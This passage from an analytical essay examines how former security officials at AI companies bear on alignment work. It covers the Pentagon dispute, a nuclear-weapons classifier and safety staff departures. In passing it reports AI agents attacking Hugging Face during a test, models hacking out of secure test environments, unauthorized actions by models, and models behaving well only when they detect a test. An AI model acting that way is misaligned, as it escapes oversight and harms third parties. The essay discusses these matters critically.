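Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Anthropic can still sell to other agencies, and contractors can use Claude for unrelated business.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gave an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups receive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed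 rulings that favored the executive branch.

The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. It told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers also contacted the company with concerns. Lin blocked the broadest restrictions within a month, so the losses were probably much smaller.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon dispute led to this action.

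### How much the former officials mattered

Anthropic had access to the people making the decision. Amodei exchanged emails with an under secretary for three months and met Defense Secretary Hegseth in person. Former officials might have helped arrange that contact or helped Anthropic understand what the Pentagon wanted, but they could not make Hegseth accept limits he had already ordered the department to reject.

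OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's main demand, so its success is weak evidence that its former officials were more effective. xAI also accepted it, without any documented hire comparable to Mulligan or Larson. At most, OpenAI's officials can plausibly take credit for quickly finding wording that both sides could defend. Outsiders would need to see the drafts of OpenAI's contract and know who wrote them to tell whether the officials did this.

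It is also impossible to know how Anthropic would have fared without the former officials it hired. The government kept talking to the company after the designation, and in April news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Former officials may have helped maintain some of those relationships, although demand for the model is enough to explain them.

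The dispute is better evidence on whether recruits from the security agencies make a company do what the Pentagon wants. Former National Security Council staff ran Anthropic's policy work, yet the company gave up Pentagon business to keep two limits on its models. Its recruits may have argued for compromise in private, but if they did, Amodei overruled them.

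## Effects on alignment work inside the companies

AI companies use the word "safety" for at least three goals: keeping thieves from copying their models, keeping users from doing harm with them, and alignment, which means getting the models to do what their developers and users intend. A company can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during a test, with no thief or malicious user involved.

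| Goal | Example of failure | What former security officials know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | A foreign agency copies the model weights | A great deal, since many of them spent their careers on it |
| Preventing misuse | A user gets help designing a weapon | How weapons and attacks work, but seldom how to build a filter |
| Alignment | A model deceives its developers | Little about how training shapes a model, but something about containing an insider |

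Alignment researchers study how training gives a model its aims and how to tell when those aims differ from what the developers wanted. Counterintelligence officers also look for hidden aims, but they examine debts, relationships and travel, which a model does not have. Even alignment specialists are far from a solution. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

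Security veterans can help more with containment. Much the same precautions apply to a model that might disobey as to an employee who might be a spy. The company can limit what the model can reach, require a person to approve dangerous steps, and keep logs that the model cannot alter. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee models, wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments. Someone who had defended military networks could probably help build more secure ones. This would limit the damage from a misaligned model but would not improve its alignment.

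### Why theft matters to alignment

Theft of a model's weights can undo years of safety work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add external safeguards such as filters and abuse monitoring. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the external safeguards, and can usually retrain it to stop refusing for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build.

OpenAI used similar reasoning when it limited its Pentagon agreement to the cloud, where its own safeguards keep running, and said it was not giving the military "guardrails off" versions.

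Security measures protect a deceptive model from theft just as well as an honest one. Keeping the weights from a rival may give a company more time, but that helps alignment only if its managers use the time to work on it.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the clearest case of weapons expertise improving a safeguard. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment probing Claude for dangerous answers. They gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building nuclear weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that works much like an email spam filter, and announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

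Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share everything it knew and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the agency had supplied and ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since its only errors were missed weapons prompts, nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so roughly 80 were probably harmless. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false alarm rate could be about 3%. Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, and a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms per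 million harmless conversations.

Anthropic's classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as being about the news. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project security theater. According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right that Anthropic cannot take credit for withholding secrets Claude doesn't have. But a model might still help someone assemble scattered public information, and the classifier can alert Anthropic to people who try. The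 NNSA's testers may know how much Claude could help, but they have not published their results.

The experts who worked on the classifier were serving officials whom Anthropic did not have to hire. It named two former heads of the NNSA to its advisory council six days after announcing the classifier. The project is therefore good evidence for working with security agencies, but it offers much weaker support for recruiting from them.

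Anthropic has since tried to hire more people with this expertise. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes job advertisements for analysts of nuclear, chemical and explosive threats, with salaries in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. Anthropic wanted people with real-world knowledge of these fields who could think like an attacker, and government weapons laboratories are an obvious place to find them. These analysts would work on misuse, though, rather than on whether Claude has the aims its developers intended.

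### Whether officials carry warnings to the government

A former official might also help alignment by persuading old colleagues to take it seriously. Many people in government distrust warnings from a company that profits from the technology, and they may listen more readily to someone they have worked with.

James Baker, the Pentagon strategist who joined Anthropic in May 2026, is the best example so far. He advised defense secretaries for a decade, so his public warning about recursive self-improvement probably carries more weight than the same warning would from a machine learning researcher.

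Tarun Chhabra's Senate testimony in December 2025 is a less encouraging example. Chhabra introduced Anthropic as a company building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI, but he organized his argument around three races with China, none of which concerned whether AI does what people intend. The subcommittee deals with East Asia, so he could hardly have ignored China. Still, Congress is likely to invite a former export control official to discuss export controls, even if he also wants to warn it about other things.

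The companies can also use their security connections to defend their position. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark why private companies should develop AI if it is as dangerous as nuclear technology. Clark began his answer with Anthropic's work with the NNSA. That work may have made Claude safer, but it doesn't settle who should control the technology.

### Boaz Barak and the cleared researchers

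When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it promised that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time. This could be useful for alignment because the researchers would see how models behave in work that few outsiders observe.

Classified work also has drawbacks. Many of OpenAI's researchers are foreign and could not get a security clearance. Researchers who do get one cannot publish classified findings or discuss them with colleagues who lack one. OpenAI has not disclosed how many alignment researchers it has assigned to this work or how much of their time it takes.

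Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who helped explain the agreement to staff, defended it in a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He would have preferred to concentrate on science, health care and education, and if some company had to work on weapons or spying, he would rather it were not OpenAI. But he thought the agreement and the publicity around it gave the industry a chance to deal with a risk it had neglected, the use of AI to undermine democracy.

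He asked readers to imagine that AI agents had replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service and that the agency's leaders ordered investigations of their political enemies. A human auditor follows the news and might recognize what was happening, then refuse or tell a journalist, but an AI agent might see only a name and a tax return. Each agent could be well aligned in the ordinary sense and still take part in the persecution.

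Barak therefore wants companies to test for mass surveillance and similar abuses, as they already test for help with biological weapons. He thought the technical safeguards mattered more than the contract's exact wording. The safeguards would not need to catch every improper request, because mass surveillance requires a huge number of them.

His case depends on OpenAI building those tests, and he acknowledged that it was too soon to claim success. He also conceded much of the argument about crowding out. He wrote that AI companies have "limited resources and attention span" and that clearances would complicate an already unfamiliar task. He was confident that researchers could solve the problem with enough time, but less sure they would have that time.

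An alignment researcher who designs a test for surveillance has less time to study why models deceive people. Barak would still call this safety work, and he has a good case, but its main purpose is to prevent misuse by a customer.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on "safety revisionism"

The usual worry is that military work will displace alignment research. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more radical argument that the companies' talk of alignment has itself helped bring unreliable AI into military use by replacing an older, stricter idea of safety.

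Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for analyzing the risks of nuclear power. Starr argued that engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how many deaths were tolerable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in daily life. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept rivalry with China as an excuse for skipping the step of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

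No public body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies have instead chosen their own, citing an arms race and speculative dangers to human existence. They call this "safety revisionism" because the companies keep the terms of safety engineering but change their meaning.

A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers can require it to meet a numerical limit on failures. Under one common industrial standard, a safety system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest level at most once in ten. AI companies have used the same term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe," without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability.

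Khlaaf and Myers West make the same objection to general tests of a model's abilities. Regulators certify an aircraft design for particular conditions, and good scores on unrelated tests would not justify approving it. Similarly, a model's general scores are weak evidence that it can translate an intercepted Arabic phone call accurately enough for someone to choose a target. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which Joseph Larson helped set up before he joined OpenAI, for evaluating models' general capabilities instead of applying established military safety practice.

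They fear that officials will see familiar words and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety." The military would then come to depend on models that make unpredictable mistakes and give adversaries new ways to attack, and the United States would weaken itself while trying to stay ahead of China. They also fear that low military standards will spread to policing, energy and other civilian uses.

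One weakness in their argument is its treatment of alignment. They call it speculative that a model might cause harm on its own, but they wrote that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Conventional engineering alone may not handle that kind of failure, because it relies heavily on testing, and a model could pass by behaving well only when it detects a test. The military would need alignment research to trust the results of the tests that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

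They also wrote that neural networks cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data. That claim looks too strong now that OpenAI has announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, though a battlefield is much messier than mathematics.

In 2026, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is the kind of judgment a safety engineer would make, and lost Pentagon business as a result. This is further evidence against the idea that companies invoke alignment mainly to speed up military adoption.

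Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger argument about who sets the limits. Anthropic's executives decided that Claude was not reliable enough, and Pentagon officials thought the decision was theirs. Neither side published an acceptable failure rate, and the public had no say in setting one. Hiring former officials does not fix this, because they no longer represent the public.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

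OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to it, according to Lawfare. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team, which had around 20 members. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute." Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) reports his complaint that products had come before safety. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work and would delay releases if necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

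Paul Nakasone, Sasha Baker and Aristedes Mahairas joined OpenAI after the team collapsed, so none of them could have caused it. Katrina Mulligan had been there for three months, but she ran partnerships with security agencies and did not allocate computing power. Investigators and policy staff also use very little computing power. Leike lacked it because OpenAI needed it to train and run its products.

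Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in the spring of 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI, and that this had a "chilling effect." Anna Makanju, the former NSC official, was then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, so at least one former security official held a senior policy role. But any company's lobbyists might dislike research suggesting that its product is dangerous, whatever their previous careers.

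OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety work, and people kept leaving. The table lists the main closures and resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some resignations by people who did not work on alignment.

| Date | Who left or what closed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team; Jan Leike | Leike cited too little computing power and a focus on products |
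| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI readiness team; Miles Brundage | Brundage thought his research would have more impact outside |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | OpenAI described a routine reorganization |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic safety researcher | Several world crises, and pressure to set aside what mattered most |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT |
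| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI robotics | The Pentagon agreement |
| 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems | OpenAI said it was integrating safety with model development |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | The race to build self-improving AI |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI safety team | Too little care between product launches |

Kalinowski is the only person in the table who left mainly over military work, and she worked on robots rather than alignment. If defense work had been sidelining alignment researchers, at least one of those who left would probably have said so. They may have had reasons to keep quiet, but several were blunt about other failings.

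The Mission Alignment team lasted sixteen months, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), and its leader, Joshua Achiam, moved to a new post. Tech Brew (2026) covered Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations, which came in the same week.

When Heidecke left, OpenAI told WIRED that integrating safety with model development would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That may be true, because a separate team can find out about a problem too late to change anything. But a separate team can object more easily than one whose manager has to deliver the model. OpenAI put Mia Glaese, a researcher and not a former official, in charge of the combined work.

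### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whether or not other companies did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and adds published safety goals and regular risk reports.

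Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors continued. The argument is serious, but it makes the policy much weaker, because a company in a race will nearly always have a competitor that has not stopped.

Anthropic's new policy was probably not a concession to the Pentagon, though it looked like one because it was released the same week that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company. A rewrite like this takes months, the new policy did not give Hegseth what he wanted, and Anthropic publicly refused his terms days later.

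The rewrite also does not seem to reflect security staff gaining influence at the expense of alignment researchers. If they had, Anthropic might have made firmer promises about theft while loosening the others. Instead, it gave protection against the most capable states as an example of something no company can achieve alone.

### Why Jacob Coxon and David Robinson resigned

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." He had spent three years at the two companies working on the first and largest stage of training models, and had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously.

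Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed no competitor would be as responsible, so they had to get there first. Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate under that much pressure, but, as Stanciuc points out, he did not call it fake.

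CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his view that entering the final stage of this race was "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack." He hoped American companies could agree to slow down but did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. He suggested that stopping such a race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

His mention of a global race suggests one way former officials could harm alignment work without taking researchers or chips from it. If they make competition with China seem more urgent, managers have another reason not to slow down. But Anthropic was using that argument before most of its former officials arrived, and Coxon's account of the company mainly describes its distrust of other AI companies. Marks, who responded to Coxon in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial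 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. But on August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month after Coxon left Anthropic. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," which he said were growing as the systems became more capable.

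Robinson blamed the pace of launches, not his colleagues. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants by planning slowly and building in several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

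Many of the people Robinson had in mind probably work in government or the military, which run reactors and handle nuclear weapons. His complaint is therefore partly an argument for hiring more people from the security world, though he wants engineers who prevent accidents rather than officials who know how to sell to the Pentagon. Khlaaf and Myers West also want AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering, although they are much more skeptical of alignment research than he is.

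Secrecy is a more convincing example of harm from security work. By early October 2026, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. The researchers may have broken reasonable rules, and it is not public whether former FBI or CIA staff took part in the investigation. But safety researchers often need advice from people outside the company, and strict insider-risk programs can make them afraid to ask for it.

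### The missing figures

The available numbers are poor evidence of whether security work has displaced alignment work. Revelio Labs counted 33 people among Anthropic's 2026 counterintelligence hires. Even if each earned $500,000 a year, the top of the range OpenAI advertised for an investigator, they would cost about $16.5 million a year, or around 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2025. Anthropic could easily afford that without cutting its alignment team.

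The best-known public figure for alignment computing power is the 20% that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team, but *Fortune* reported that the team never received it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes the share of its computing power that goes to alignment research, or a count of alignment staff that outsiders could compare from year to year.

Quarterly figures for both since 2023 would do much to settle the question, if the companies defined alignment the same way throughout. Otherwise a company could count its nuclear analysts or investigators as safety staff and appear to be investing more in alignment. If alignment's share fell after former officials arrived, and fell most at the companies with the most defense work, the case for crowding out would be much stronger. If it fell before major product launches instead, Leike and Robinson would have the better explanation.

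The companies would also need to disclose how many hours their cleared alignment researchers spend on defense projects and how often security reviews delay or block safety papers, but publishing these figures would give spies little useful information.
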